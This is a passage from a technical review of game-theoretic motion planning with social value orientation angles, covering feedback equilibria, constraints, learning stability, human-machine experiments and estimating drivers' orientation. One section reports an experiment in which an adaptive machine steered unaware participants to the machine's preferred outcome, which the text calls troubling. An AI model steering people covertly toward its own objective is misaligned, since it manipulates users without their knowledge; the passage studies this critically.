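The same calculation gives a limit of 67.7° for a best response, close to the reported 67.5°, so the fourth blow-up lies beyond the limit. That leaves three blow-ups, but Calderone and Oishi report two. Including the heavier tracking weight at the end of their run only moves the three to roughly 40°, 53° and 65°, so it does not explain the difference. The formula explains why faster swings need larger angles, but it does not reproduce the simulation.

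If the run has 100 steps instead of 50, the cost function gives slow patterns lower values, and six blow-ups fit below the limit instead of three. The lowest angle falls to about 34°, near the 33.7° of the single-step game. Engineers should therefore recheck a cost function when they change the planning horizon.

### When players respond to each other

In feedback play with quadratic costs, engineers usually restrict each player to linear rules, uᵢ = −Kᵢx, with a separate matrix Kᵢ for each step. The game no longer reduces to one stacked quadratic game, because each player's early actions change the other's later ones.

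Instead, one works backwards from the last step. Let Zᵢ be the matrix that gives player i's remaining reweighted cost from any state, and let Zᵢ⁺ be the same matrix one step later. Write Q̃ᵢ for cos θᵢ · Qᵢ + sin θᵢ · Q₋ᵢ. If the desired states are zero, the coupled Riccati equations are

(cos θᵢ · Rᵢ + GᵢᵀZᵢ⁺Gᵢ) Kᵢ + GᵢᵀZᵢ⁺G₋ᵢK₋ᵢ = GᵢᵀZᵢ⁺F

Zᵢ = Q̃ᵢ + cos θᵢ · KᵢᵀRᵢKᵢ + sin θᵢ · K₋ᵢᵀR₋ᵢK₋ᵢ + CᵀZᵢ⁺C

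with C = F − G₁K₁ − G₂K₂. At the last step, Zᵢ⁺ is the reweighted cost of the final state. The first line, written for both players, is a set of linear equations for K₁ and K₂. Solving it and putting the result into the second line gives Zᵢ, and one then moves back a step.

When both angles are 0°, these are the standard equations that Chiu and colleagues use. Any other angle adds the term with sin θᵢ, which is the other player's effort. A considerate driver in feedback play therefore takes into account that cutting in will make the other driver brake. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (Janani S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) allows costs with such a term but requires the weights on the state to be positive semidefinite, which rules out rewarding any state. A preference for distance violates that requirement.

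The two-step game is small enough to solve both ways. The table shows the gap after the first and second moves when both players have the same angle.

| Angle of each player | Open-loop | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.35, then 2.48 | 2.44, then 2.49 |
| 20° | 4.7, then 5.3 | 5.6, then 5.5 |
| 30° | 11.8, then 15.4 | 27.1, then 22.7 |
| 45° | −8.6, then −3.8 | −8.6, then −3.8 |

Selfish players move further on the first step in feedback play because each expects the other to back away in response. The difference is small at 0° and large at 30°. The gap goes to infinity at 32.3° instead of 34.9°. Between about 36° and 38° there is no feedback equilibrium, because the second-step reactions are so strong that a player can always do better by making a bigger first move.

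When both players' angles are 45°, open-loop and feedback play are the same. Each player's incentive to influence the other's second move is proportional to 1 − w₁w₂, where w is the tangent of a player's angle, so it vanishes when the angles add up to 90°. Both players are then minimising the same mixture of costs, so neither wants the other to act differently. This holds in any linear-quadratic game in which that mixture has a single minimum, which is then both the open-loop and the feedback equilibrium.

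For other pairs of angles, open-loop results do not carry over to feedback play. These results include Calderone and Oishi's paths between the corner equilibria, their ellipses and their count of blow-ups, as well as the rule that strictly convex costs and a positive det M are safe for angles adding up to 90° or less. An engineer whose planner computes feedback rules therefore has to search for blow-ups numerically.

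#### How far apart the two equilibria can be

Chiu and colleagues studied the difference between open-loop and feedback equilibria for players who control separate vehicles and care about each other's positions. They set to zero every row of player i's state weights Qᵢ that does not belong to player i's own vehicle. The deleted rows describe how the player's cost would change if the other vehicle moved, which matters only if the player can make it move. Solving the feedback equations with the trimmed weights gives the open-loop equilibrium of the original game. The two equilibria therefore coincide if trimming does not change the feedback rules, and Chiu and colleagues bound the difference in terms of the size of the deleted rows.

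They also generated 10,000 random two-player games of ten steps. In one that they examined closely, the open-loop and feedback trajectories stayed within 0.5% of each other. In another, the trajectories differed by up to 300%. Many games had a large deleted part but almost no difference between the trajectories, so a large deleted part does not show that there is a problem, although a small one can reassure an engineer. In further simulations, the difference tended to be larger when the two vehicles had different dynamics, such as a car and a bicycle.

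These theorems assume that each player's cost contains only that player's effort and never rewards any state. An orientation angle other than 0° violates the first assumption, and a reward for distance violates the second.

Real encounters can also fall between the two kinds of play, as when an automated car tracks a pedestrian who is looking at a phone. Janani S K and colleagues derive equilibrium equations for games in which only one player observes the state and responds to it. They assume that every player knows from the start who can see whom, but the pedestrian in this example may not know that the car is tracking them.

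### How many feedback equilibria there are

A linear-quadratic game with a fixed number of steps has exactly one feedback equilibrium in linear rules if the equations for K₁ and K₂ have a single solution at every step. Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* that no known condition on the costs and dynamics guarantees this in advance. If the game goes on forever, it can have several equilibria.

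The one-number game of Cavalagli and colleagues, in which two players push a state s back towards zero, shows what the extra equilibria look like. Each player's push is a fixed multiple of the state, m₁s or m₂s, and the state changes by the factor c = a + m₁ + m₂ at every step. Without discounting, and with equal weights on the state and on effort, player i's total cost from a starting state of 1 is

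(1 + mᵢ²) / (1 − c²)

Suppose a = 3, so the state triples at every step if neither player acts. In the balanced equilibrium, both multiples are −1.30 and each player's cost is 3.2. There are also two lopsided equilibria, in which one player uses −2.22 and has a cost of 6.6, while the other uses −0.45 and has a cost of 1.4. The player using −2.22 cannot lower their cost by acting less strongly, because the state would then shrink too slowly. In every case that Cavalagli and colleagues tested, the balanced equilibrium had the lowest joint cost.

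Their analysis covers selfish players, but adding the angle is straightforward. If both players give the other's cost the weight w = tan θ, player 1 minimises

(1 + w + m₁² + wm₂²) / (1 − c²)

and player 2 does the same with the multiples exchanged. Setting both slopes to zero and subtracting one equation from the other leaves two possibilities. Either m₁ = m₂, or wc² + (1 − w)ac = 1. The second gives the lopsided equilibria. For a = 3 it has no real solution once both angles exceed about 7°, because a player with even slight concern for the other takes over some of the work. In this game, then, mutual consideration removes the unfair equilibria and leaves only the balanced one.

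Larger games can have many more feedback Nash equilibria. With a single shared state and N players, the maximum is 2ᴺ − 1, which is three for two players and seven for three. Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, give a method for finding them all. They also show that discounting can produce equilibria in which the state grows without limit, because the players discount future costs faster than those costs grow. *On finite-horizon approximation of an infinite-horizon feedback Nash equilibrium* (2025) constructs a game with three state variables that has infinitely many feedback equilibria.

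Many planners look a fixed number of steps ahead and replan as they go, which leaves the choice of equilibrium implicit. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that a finite-horizon game can produce any of the infinite-horizon equilibria, given the right penalty on the final state. In an example with three equilibria, they tried a million combinations of final penalties, and the backward calculation settled on one of the two outer equilibria. In other games it cycled or never settled. A final penalty that an engineer added only to make a car arrive on time may therefore determine which player exerts most of the effort.

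### Hard constraints and who makes room

In the crossing simulation, the reward for distance between the agents does not prevent a collision. Both desired paths reach the centre at the halfway point. Because the agents have mirror-image costs, the displacement from one to the other stays along the same diagonal in the selfish equilibrium. It reverses direction by the end, so it must pass through zero, and the agents meet near the centre.

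Planners for real vehicles often add a constraint that keeps the players at least a minimum distance apart, so the actions available to each player depend on what the other does. A generalised Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions in which each player does as well as possible among the actions that the other's choice allows. *A Game-Theoretic MPC Planner for Cooperative and Adversarial Drone Coordination* (2026) uses a minimum-distance constraint for cooperating drones and contrasts it with earlier work that only penalised closeness.

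Constraints of this kind make the problem non-convex. Two cars can cross safely if either goes first, but the average of the two plans puts both in the junction at once. The game can then have several equilibria, so it can again represent the standoff, which a quadratic game with a single equilibrium cannot. Gradient-based solvers find an equilibrium near their starting guess and can miss the others.

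Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, search more widely. For any pair of plans, they add up how much each driver could gain by switching to another permitted plan. The total is zero at an equilibrium and positive elsewhere. They search for the lowest total by moving a swarm of candidate pairs through the space of plans, which takes less than 50 milliseconds. They tested the method with an automated Renault Zoé and a human driver at an unsignalled crossing on a test track near Versailles. To save time, the program compares each plan with only a random sample of alternatives, so it can underestimate the possible gain and accept a pair of plans that is not quite an equilibrium.

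#### Dividing the responsibility

A shared constraint can also leave open how far each player has to move. Suppose the players in the two-position game get no reward for distance (p = 0) but must stay at least 2 apart. Their targets are 1 apart, so they have to move a total of 1 unit farther apart. If player 2 doesn't move, player 1's best response is to move the whole unit. If player 2 moves 0.3, player 1's best response is to move 0.7. Every division of the unit between them is an equilibrium.

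The usual way to choose among the equilibria is to require both players to have the same Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much a player's cost would fall if the constraint were relaxed slightly. This gives the normalised equilibrium, in which each player in this example moves half a unit. ALGAMES, a widely used solver for constrained dynamic games, also uses a common multiplier.

Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility*, let the multipliers differ, setting the human's to α times a common value and the robot's to 1 − α times that value. In the two-position example with equal q, α is the share of the unit that the human moves. In their simulations, a human and a robot carry a three-metre load, and the robot can move twice as fast. With α = 0.05, the human walks almost straight to the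 destination while the robot takes a longer way round. With α = 0.5, they share the effort more equally, but when there is an obstacle the human has to follow a complicated path that a real person would struggle to reproduce. The simulated human either plays the computed equilibrium or follows a fixed path.

Racing rules divide responsibility more sharply. *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) gives the collision constraint only to the attacker, the car that is trying to overtake. Constraining the defender too would add no safety, since any pair of plans that satisfies the attacker's constraint is already free of collisions. But it could encourage aggressive driving, because the attacker could then count on the defender to get out of the way. In the two-position example, constraining only player 1 leaves one equilibrium, in which player 1 moves the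 whole unit.

The orientation angle cannot settle who makes room when both players choose at once. With p = 0, player 2's cost depends only on player 2's position, which player 1 takes as given. Moving further would raise player 1's cost without, as far as player 1 can tell, lowering player 2's. Every division of the unit therefore remains an equilibrium for every pair of angles from 0° up to but not including 90°. Replacing a reward for distance with a hard constraint removes one source of blow-ups, but may also remove the angle's influence on who makes room.

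That influence returns if one player moves first. Suppose player 1 commits to moving a distance m and player 2 has to supply the remaining 1 − m. Player 1 then minimises ½qm² + tan θ₁ · ½q(1 − m)², which gives

m = tan θ₁ / (1 + tan θ₁)

A selfish leader does not move, a leader at 30° moves 0.37 of the unit, and a prosocial leader moves half. In this case, choosing the angle for a machine that moves first also sets its share of responsibility, and vice versa.

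## Whether people and machines reach the equilibrium

Players at a Nash equilibrium have no reason to leave it, but they may not reach it if they start elsewhere. This matters because drivers at a junction don't solve equations to find the equilibrium. People are more likely to adjust a little, notice whether things got better, and adjust again.

Gradient play is a simple model of this. At each step both players shift their action a little in the direction that lowers their own cost:

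new u₁ = u₁ − γ₁ · (slope of player 1's cost in u₁)

new u₂ = u₂ − γ₂ · (slope of player 2's cost in u₂)

The learning speeds γ₁ and γ₂ set how far each player moves. If the players have orientation angles, the reweighted costs apply. An equilibrium is stable if players who start close to it move back towards it. In a quadratic game, players reach a stable equilibrium from any starting point.

Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, work out when this happens for one-dimensional actions. Let a be the rate at which player 1's slope changes with u₁, and b the rate at which it changes with u₂. Let c and d be the same rates for player 2's slope, again with u₁ first. With equal learning speeds and small steps, the equilibrium is stable exactly when

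a + d > 0 and ad − bc > 0

If both players have a best response, a and d are positive, so the first condition holds. The second condition depends on ad − bc, the determinant that is zero at the blow-ups.

The determinant normally changes sign at a blow-up, so crossing one turns a stable equilibrium into an unstable one, or the reverse. This explains why selfish players never settle in the strictly convex example with γ = 9π/16, while players whose orientations are both above 13.5° do. In the two-position game with p = 6, the equilibrium is stable when both players have the same orientation up to 33.7°, and unstable above that.

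The table shows gradient play in that game. Both players start at their targets, with a gap of 1. At each step, player 1 moves by 0.05 times the slope of J₁ + tan θ · J₂, and player 2 moves by 0.05 times the slope of the corresponding sum for player 2.

| Angle of each player | Equilibrium gap | Gap after 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 5.5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
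| 30° | 18.7 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 12.8 | 18.6 |
| 35° | −49.7 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 25.8 | 322 |
| 45° | −5.0 | 2.2 | 9.9 | 225 | 500 million |

At 35° and 45°, the players swap sides in the equilibrium, but they would actually stay on their own sides and move apart without end. Even if two prosocial players started at a gap of −5.1, close to their equilibrium of −5, they would be at −5.12 after one step, and their distance from the equilibrium would keep growing by 20% per step. A program that solves the equations and reports −5 has found a Nash equilibrium, but that equilibrium is a poor prediction of what anyone would do.

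The first few steps hardly differ between 30° and 35°, so an engineer who tests a planner only in short encounters could miss that it would diverge in longer ones.

### Unequal speeds and longer actions

A person and a machine seldom learn at the same speed. Chasnov and colleagues prove that when actions are one-dimensional, a stable Nash equilibrium stays stable at every ratio of learning speeds.

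They also show that gradient play can settle at points that are not Nash equilibria. Suppose that in the two-position game with p = 6, player 1 has an orientation of 70°, just above the cut-off for having a best response, and player 2 has one of −60°. Player 1 retreats and player 2 follows to spoil the distance between them. If they learn at equal speeds, they come to rest at 12.3 and 1.8. Player 1 is then at the peak of the reweighted cost and would do better by moving in either direction, but player 2's pursuit keeps returning the pair to this point. If player 1 learns about ten times as fast as player 2, the resting point becomes unstable. Chasnov and colleagues prove that for any stable point that isn't a Nash equilibrium, some ratio of learning speeds makes it unstable.

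For longer actions, an engineer has to check every eigenvalue, because two unstable directions cancel each other's effect on the sign of the determinant. In the two-step game, when both players are at 45°, past both blow-ups, the determinant is positive again, but the players would move away from the equilibrium in two independent patterns instead of one.

The players' learning speeds can also affect whether an equilibrium is stable. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) show two exceptions in a companion paper on longer actions. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every Nash equilibrium with strictly upward-curving costs is stable at any ratio of speeds. In a potential game, where both players in effect descend the same function, an equilibrium can be unstable, but changing the speeds does not make a stable one unstable. Two players whose angles add up to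 90° are in effect playing a potential game, since both minimise multiples of the same cost. A game between a selfish driver and a mildly considerate machine generally falls into neither class, so an equilibrium that is stable when the machine learns slowly could become unstable when it learns fast.

### When one player anticipates the other

In gradient play, each player treats the other's action as fixed, even though it is about to change. A player who knows how the other will react can do better by acting as the leader in a Stackelberg game. At the Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses the action with the best outcome for the leader, given the follower's best response to it.

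If player 1 leads in the two-position game with p = 6 and both players are selfish, player 2 backs away by 3/7 of a unit for every unit that player 1 moves outwards. Each unit player 1 moves therefore adds 10/7 units to the distance between them, so player 1 goes to 2.08 instead of 1.25, and player 2 ends up at −1.61. The leader's cost falls from −13.1 to −15.8. The follower's cost falls much further, to −28.5, because the leader has done most of the moving.

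An observer who assumed that these two players were at a Nash equilibrium would conclude that player 1 had an angle of 23°. Foresight enters player 1's equation in the same place as concern for the other player, and the apparent value of tan θ is 3/7. This is a serious problem for inferring people's orientation from where they end up, because experiments suggest that people do have this kind of foresight.

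### People against an adaptive machine

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three online experiments, each with 20 new participants. *Scientific Reports* published them in August 2025. Participants moved a cursor left or right, which set their action h between −1 and 1. A bar on the screen showed their current cost, and their only instruction was to keep it as small as possible. They could not see the machine's action m. The costs were

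person: ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine: ½m² + h² − hm

The experimenters chose these numbers so that different theories of how the two would play predict different places on the screen.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
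| Both predict each other's reactions | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

#### Changing the machine's speed

In the first experiment the machine used gradient play. The slope of its cost in m is m − h, so each update moved it a fraction α of the way towards the person's current action. At α = 0 the machine stayed at its Nash action of −0.2, and at α = 1 it copied the person at once. Participants played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven values of α. The program mirrored the screen at random to stop people from memorising a good position.

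People ended up near the Nash equilibrium when playing the slowest machine and near the Stackelberg equilibrium with themselves as leader when playing the fastest. At the slowest speed, their actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg value but not from the Nash value, and the reverse was true at the fastest. With 20 people, the tests could have missed moderate deviations from the predicted values, but the shift from one side of the screen to the other is clear.

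Two players who both used gradient play would not produce this shift. Changing their speeds alters the path they take, and possibly whether they reach the equilibrium, but not the points where the slopes are zero. People must therefore have been doing something else. They probably moved the cursor, waited briefly and looked at the bar. If the machine has hardly moved in that time, they learn how their own action affects their cost. If it has already responded, they learn the combined effect of their action and its response, which is what a Stackelberg leader needs to know. They can learn this without understanding the machine.

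Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, tested this idea with a simulated person who tries a small move in each direction, lets the machine take ten steps in response, and keeps the direction that led to the lower cost. The simulated person reached the Nash equilibrium against a slow machine and the Stackelberg equilibrium against a fast one, even with 64 numbers to choose.

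#### Changing the machine's policy

In the other two experiments, the machine followed a rule m = L · h and changed the slope L between pairs of 20-second trials. In the second experiment, it added a small constant to its rule in one trial of each pair and measured how the person's action changed in response. It then switched to the rule that would be best if the person kept reacting that way. Starting from L = 1, the theory predicts slopes of 1.17, 1.26, 1.30 and so on up to 1.35. At that point each side correctly predicts the other's reactions, which is called a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium.

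Over ten rounds, the slopes of both players' reactions shifted significantly towards the predicted values, but their actions did not shift significantly. The machine did worse as a result. In theory, its cost rises from 0.020 to 0.043 while the person's falls, so predicting the other player better does not guarantee a better outcome.

In the third experiment, the machine tried two slopes, compared its own cost under each, and moved L in the direction that lowered it. If L reaches 5/11, a person who minimises their own cost will choose h = 0, which puts both players at the machine's optimum. People's actions moved to h = 0 over ten rounds, and the machine's final cost was not significantly above the lowest possible. Its slopes still differed from 5/11, so the adjustment was not quite complete.

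The machine achieved this without estimating the person's cost function. Chasnov and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work, such as a 2019 study by Li and colleagues, in which the machine does estimate it. Chasnov and colleagues found the same result with a different starting slope, with nine positions for the machine's optimum, and with non-quadratic costs. When they repeated the first two experiments with non-quadratic costs, play again moved between the predicted equilibria.

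They describe the third outcome as being at the person's expense, which is true compared with the Stackelberg equilibrium. But the person does better than at the Nash equilibrium, with a cost of 0.096 instead of 0.144. The result is still troubling, because the participants could not have known that anyone was steering them, and each of their choices was sensible given what they saw on the bar.

#### A replication with a different display

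Isa and colleagues, from the same group, repeated the first experiment with 30 people for each version of the game, in which each player chose one or two numbers. Play again shifted from the Nash to the Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine became faster.

They then gave 30 other people a small map around the cursor that showed what their cost would be at nearby positions if the machine stayed where it was. This moved people towards the Nash equilibrium. The map doesn't show how the machine will respond, so people who follow it behave more like gradient players. It is misleading when the machine is fast, because the machine moves as soon as the person does, and people seem to have relied on it less in that case. Which equilibrium people reach therefore depends on what they can see as well as on how fast the machine learns.

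### Why orientation could not show

Participants in these experiments saw only their own cost, so anyone willing to accept a slightly taller bar to help the machine could not find out how. Their instructions also told them to minimise the bar, so the experimenters had in effect assigned everyone an angle of 0°. The results show that people are good at minimising an assigned cost, but the experiments did not test which cost people would choose to minimise.

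Even a participant's final position says little about orientation. A person with angle θ who treats the machine's action as fixed, playing against a machine that ends up at m = h, would come to rest at

h = −0.2 / (1 + 1.5 tan θ)

This is −0.2 for a selfish person and −0.08 for a prosocial one, and it approaches 0 as the angle approaches 90°. When the machine was fast, people went to 0.2, which no angle between 0° and 90° produces, so foresight has to be part of the explanation. A person at h = 0 could be a perfect altruist, or a selfish person whom the machine has steered there, as in the third experiment.

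Keeping the machine at −0.2 in the first experiment would separate orientation from foresight, because participants would have no reactions to anticipate. If the screen showed both costs and participants weren't told which to reduce, a selfish person should choose −0.20, a prosocial person −0.13 and a perfect altruist −0.10. The experimenters would have to decide what the machine's cost represents, since people show much less concern for a machine when nobody receives its earnings. In the original experiments, even the participants' own payment was a fixed $2, regardless of the bar's height.

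These costs also can't be used to study how people behave near a blow-up. All four determinants in the blow-up test are positive for this game, so its equilibrium stays finite and stable at every pair of angles from 0° up to 90°. The two-position game's prediction that two considerate people would drift apart remains untested.

### Pairs of people who move together

Experiments on shared movement between people are older. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) turned the prisoner's dilemma into a movement task. Two people sat side by side, and each pushed a robot's handle forward against a simulated spring to touch a bar 15 cm wide. Touching one end of the bar counted as cooperating and the other as defecting, and the stiffness of both springs depended on where both people were along their bars. In units of the original dilemma's years in prison,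 both springs had a stiffness of 3 if both people cooperated and 7 if both defected. If only one person defected, that person felt no resistance and the other person's spring had a stiffness of 10.

Eight pairs played 20 sets of 40 trials, and the ends of the bar swapped roles at random between sets. The pairs touched the bar more or less at random at the start of a set, but by the end all eight mostly defected, as the Nash equilibrium predicts. Eight other people played both roles at once, one with each hand, and mostly cooperated. In a second game, in which two people jointly pulled a virtual mass towards a target, pairs again tended towards the Nash equilibrium on average, but individual pairs varied a lot.

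The pairs with the springs hardly cooperated at all, but this doesn't show that people are selfish when they move. With these stiffnesses, someone who knew the whole game should cooperate at any angle above 23°, the same threshold as in Karpus and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. Judging by the slider measure, about half of people are above it, and Braun and colleagues note that people cooperate almost half the time in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The players in the spring experiment could not feel the other person's spring, a divider hid the other person's arm, and they had no indication that their own position made the other's work harder. Whatever their angle, players can't choose to do a favour they don't know is possible. Braun and colleagues suggest displaying the partner's force and explaining the effect, which would directly test whether missing information explains the lack of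 cooperation.

The prisoner's dilemma also makes the Nash equilibrium easy to reach, because each person only has to find which end of the bar makes their own push easier. At a junction, by contrast, a driver's best action depends on what the other driver does.

In *Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies* (Chackochan and Sanguineti, 2019), a virtual spring connected two people's hands. Both had the same start and finish, but each had to pass through a different point on the way and could not see the other's point. Each person scored higher by passing close to their own point and keeping the force in the spring low. Five pairs could only feel the force, five also saw it drawn on the screen, and five saw the partner's cursor.

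Over time, people in all three groups bent their paths towards their partner's point. A selfish player would do this as well as a considerate one, because following the partner reduces the force that lowers both scores. When the experimenters removed the spring, people quickly went back to their own paths.

Chackochan and Sanguineti compared the movements with two simulations that used quadratic costs. In the Nash equilibrium, both people pass each point at almost the same moment. If each person plans as though the other were passive, they take turns, each leading at their own point and being pulled along at the other's. Pairs who could see each other's cursor came closest to the Nash equilibrium. Those who could only feel the force were closer to taking turns, though the difference between groups was significant at only one of the two points. Each group had only five pairs, but the pattern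 makes sense because a best response to a partner's movement requires knowing that movement.

*Computational joint action* (2024) models this learning process explicitly. Each player knows their own goal but not their partner's. On each round, they predict the partner's next move, choose a good response to it, and then correct the prediction. The calculation uses the partner's movements but does not need to include the partner's goal, so two people could learn to coordinate smoothly without caring about each other.

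None of these experiments, with people or machines, appears to have measured anyone's SVO. There is decent evidence that people can reach an equilibrium of the costs they are given, but none yet that pairs of people reach the SVO equilibrium predicted from their own SVO angles.

### Robots that people can feel

When a robot and a person hold the same object, each senses the other's force, and engineers have long described this interaction as a game. *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* (2012) treats such tasks as differential games, games in continuous time in which each partner has a cost function. Experiments in this field usually test whether a game-based controller helps people, and seldom test whether people play the equilibrium.

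In *SoftNash*, Inui and Ryu (2025) had 12 people follow a moving target in three dimensions with a pen-like handle while a robot guided their hand. A robot that only minimises tracking error and its own effort tends to push against the user. Inui and Ryu therefore add a penalty, with weight τ, for departing from the person's command. At τ = 0 the robot plays the ordinary game, and as τ grows it does little more than pass the person's command through. At a moderate setting of about 2, tracking was as accurate as with a well-tuned conventional controller. The robot pushed against people much less, and they reported a lighter workload and more sense of being in control. At 5 and above, accuracy moved towards the level people reached without help.

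The weight τ differs from an orientation angle, although both make the robot less single-minded. A robot that is considerate in the SVO sense lowers the person's cost, even if that means correcting their movement, whereas the robot in this experiment defers to the person's command, whether or not the command serves them well. Inui and Ryu also define a cost for the person but don't rely on it, since the robot responds to whatever the person does. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether the person was playing a Nash equilibrium.

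*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026) addresses the question more directly, with a robot that estimates the person's cost while the two move together. Twenty people alternated between two minutes with the robot's help and one minute without it, for ten trials. In the data shown for a typical participant, the estimate rose and then levelled off after about 20 seconds, a plateau the study calls an "apparent Nash equilibrium".

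The word "apparent" is apt because a steady estimate shows that the person's behaviour has become steady relative to the robot's model, not that the model is right. The estimate could also settle if the model were wrong, for example if the person were anticipating the robot's reactions. Two drivers at a crossing also have far less than 20 seconds of continuous interaction, and one has usually gone through before either could have learned much about the other.

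## Estimating a person's orientation from how they move

Schwarting and colleagues showed in 2019 how a program could estimate a driver's orientation angle from a few seconds of movement. The program predicts how drivers with different angles would move, then checks which prediction best fits how the driver actually moves.

### From a path to an angle

The program first needs to know what drivers want. Schwarting and colleagues learn this from recorded traffic by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the driving situation, which can include delay, comfort and distance between cars. The learning method assumes that a driver chooses a sequence of actions u with a probability that grows exponentially with its total value G to that driver:

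P(u) ∝ exp(G(u))

Drivers are likely to make good choices, though they can occasionally make poor ones. The program looks for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

On the road, the program repeats five steps:

1. It observes the positions and speeds of the vehicles.
2. For each candidate angle, it predicts the path that a driver with that angle would take.
3. It compares these paths with the driver's actual path and raises the probability of the angles that fit best.
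4. It picks an angle for the automated car and solves the game using the most likely angle for everyone else. The Nash equilibrium contains both the car's plan and a forecast of the other drivers.
5. It carries out the start of the plan, then begins again with new observations.

One way to score a candidate in the third step is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the predicted and actual paths and σ is the typical error expected even when the candidate is correct. Take the two-position game with q = 20 and p = 2, and suppose the machine stays at −0.5. A selfish person with a target of 0.5 should stand at 0.61, and a prosocial one at 0.75. If the person stands at 0.72 and σ is 0.05, the selfish candidate scores 0.09 and the prosocial one 0.84. If the two were equally likely at the start, the probability that the person is prosocial is now 90%.

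Schwarting and colleagues also use a second score, which measures how far the observed path is from the best path for a driver with the candidate angle.

### The test on 92 merges

They tested the method on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101, taken from NGSIM, a public set of vehicle tracks. In the baseline, each driver plans alone and treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes. The table shows the squared position error relative to that baseline, and its square root, which is easier to read as a distance.

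| Prediction | Squared error | Typical distance error |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Game with selfish drivers | 0.947 | 0.97 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each encounter | 0.821 | 0.91 |
| Game with an angle re-estimated over time | 0.753 | 0.87 |

The paper's 25% improvement is in squared error, so the predicted positions were about 13% closer to the actual ones. Game theory alone contributed little. About half of the reduction in squared error came from giving each driver a fixed orientation angle, and just over a quarter came from letting that angle change.

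Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more likely to be competitive than the drivers they merged in front of (P < 0.002). This difference probably reflects the situation of merging more than the people who merge. Most drivers are in both positions at different times, and a driver whose lane is about to end loses much more by giving way. If the learned reward understates that loss, the method will attribute the driver's persistence to a lower angle.

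### Whether an SVO term still helps

Prediction has improved a lot since 2019. *SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) estimates each driver's angle from three seconds of movement and passes it, with the automated car's planned path, to a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into plausible paths step by step. On NGSIM, the best of its sampled paths was on average 0.28 metres from the true one over the next five seconds, compared with 0.35 metres for the strongest competitor. On HighD, a set of German motorway recordings, the figures were 0.24 and 0.31 metres. Schwarting and colleagues used a different measure, so their errors cannot be compared with these.

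Zhou and colleagues also ran their predictor with the same fixed angle for every driver.

| Angle given to the predictor | Error on NGSIM (m) | Error on HighD (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0° | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Fixed at 45° | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Fixed at 90° | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Re-estimated | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Re-estimating the angle reduces the error by 10% to 14% compared with assuming that everyone is prosocial. This gain is useful, but it does not show that the angle measures orientation. Any regularly updated summary of a person's recent driving might help as much, and Zhou and colleagues did not test this by replacing the angle with an unlabelled number that the network could use in any way.

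Other recent systems model interaction differently. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor that analyses road users' intentions jointly over time and accounts for a rough plan for the automated car. *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles* (2026) uses interaction styles learned from driving data to generate simulated traffic. Adding the styles brought all five measured characteristics of encounters closer to real traffic and reduced the mismatch by more than 84% for three of them. Differences between drivers matter for prediction, but an engineer who only wants accurate predictions does not have to express them as an SVO angle. The advantage of using the angle is that, if estimated correctly, it has a meaning outside the predictor.

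### No interaction, no information

In a simulation, Schwarting and colleagues gave a driver an orientation angle of 80° and had an automated car estimate it during a merge. While the cars were far apart, the estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain. It quickly approached 80° when the automated car neared the end of its lane and the two cars had to interact. After the merge, the estimate drifted away from 80° again.

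In the SVO equilibrium equation that Calderone and Oishi give for quadratic games, the other player's cost enters a person's equation only through terms that the person's own action can change. If there are no such terms, cos θ multiplies every remaining term and cancels, so a selfish person and an altruist at 80° move identically.

The two-position game shows this only with the penalty that fades with distance, p · exp(−g²/2), where g is the gap. With p = 2 and the machine at −0.5, a selfish person stands at 0.56 and a prosocial one at 0.62. If the machine is at −3.5, their positions differ by about 0.0001, which no sensor on a car could detect. Every candidate angle then gets practically the same score, so the program cannot estimate the person's orientation, however many observations it has.

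The simulation is also an easy test, because the simulated driver minimises the cost function that the program assumes. Real drivers have their own cost functions, which the program has no access to.

### Cautious or considerate?

Suppose the person in the two-position game gives distance a weight of p₁ and the machine gives it p₂. The person's position then satisfies

q(u₁ − r₁) = (p₁ + tan θ₁ · p₂)(u₁ − u₂)

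An observer who knows q and the target can work out the sum p₁ + tan θ₁ · p₂, but not the two terms separately. In the earlier example, with q = 20, p₂ = 2 and the machine at −0.5, everyone whose sum is 4 stands at 0.75. The table shows five such people and where they would stand in two other encounters at the same spot.

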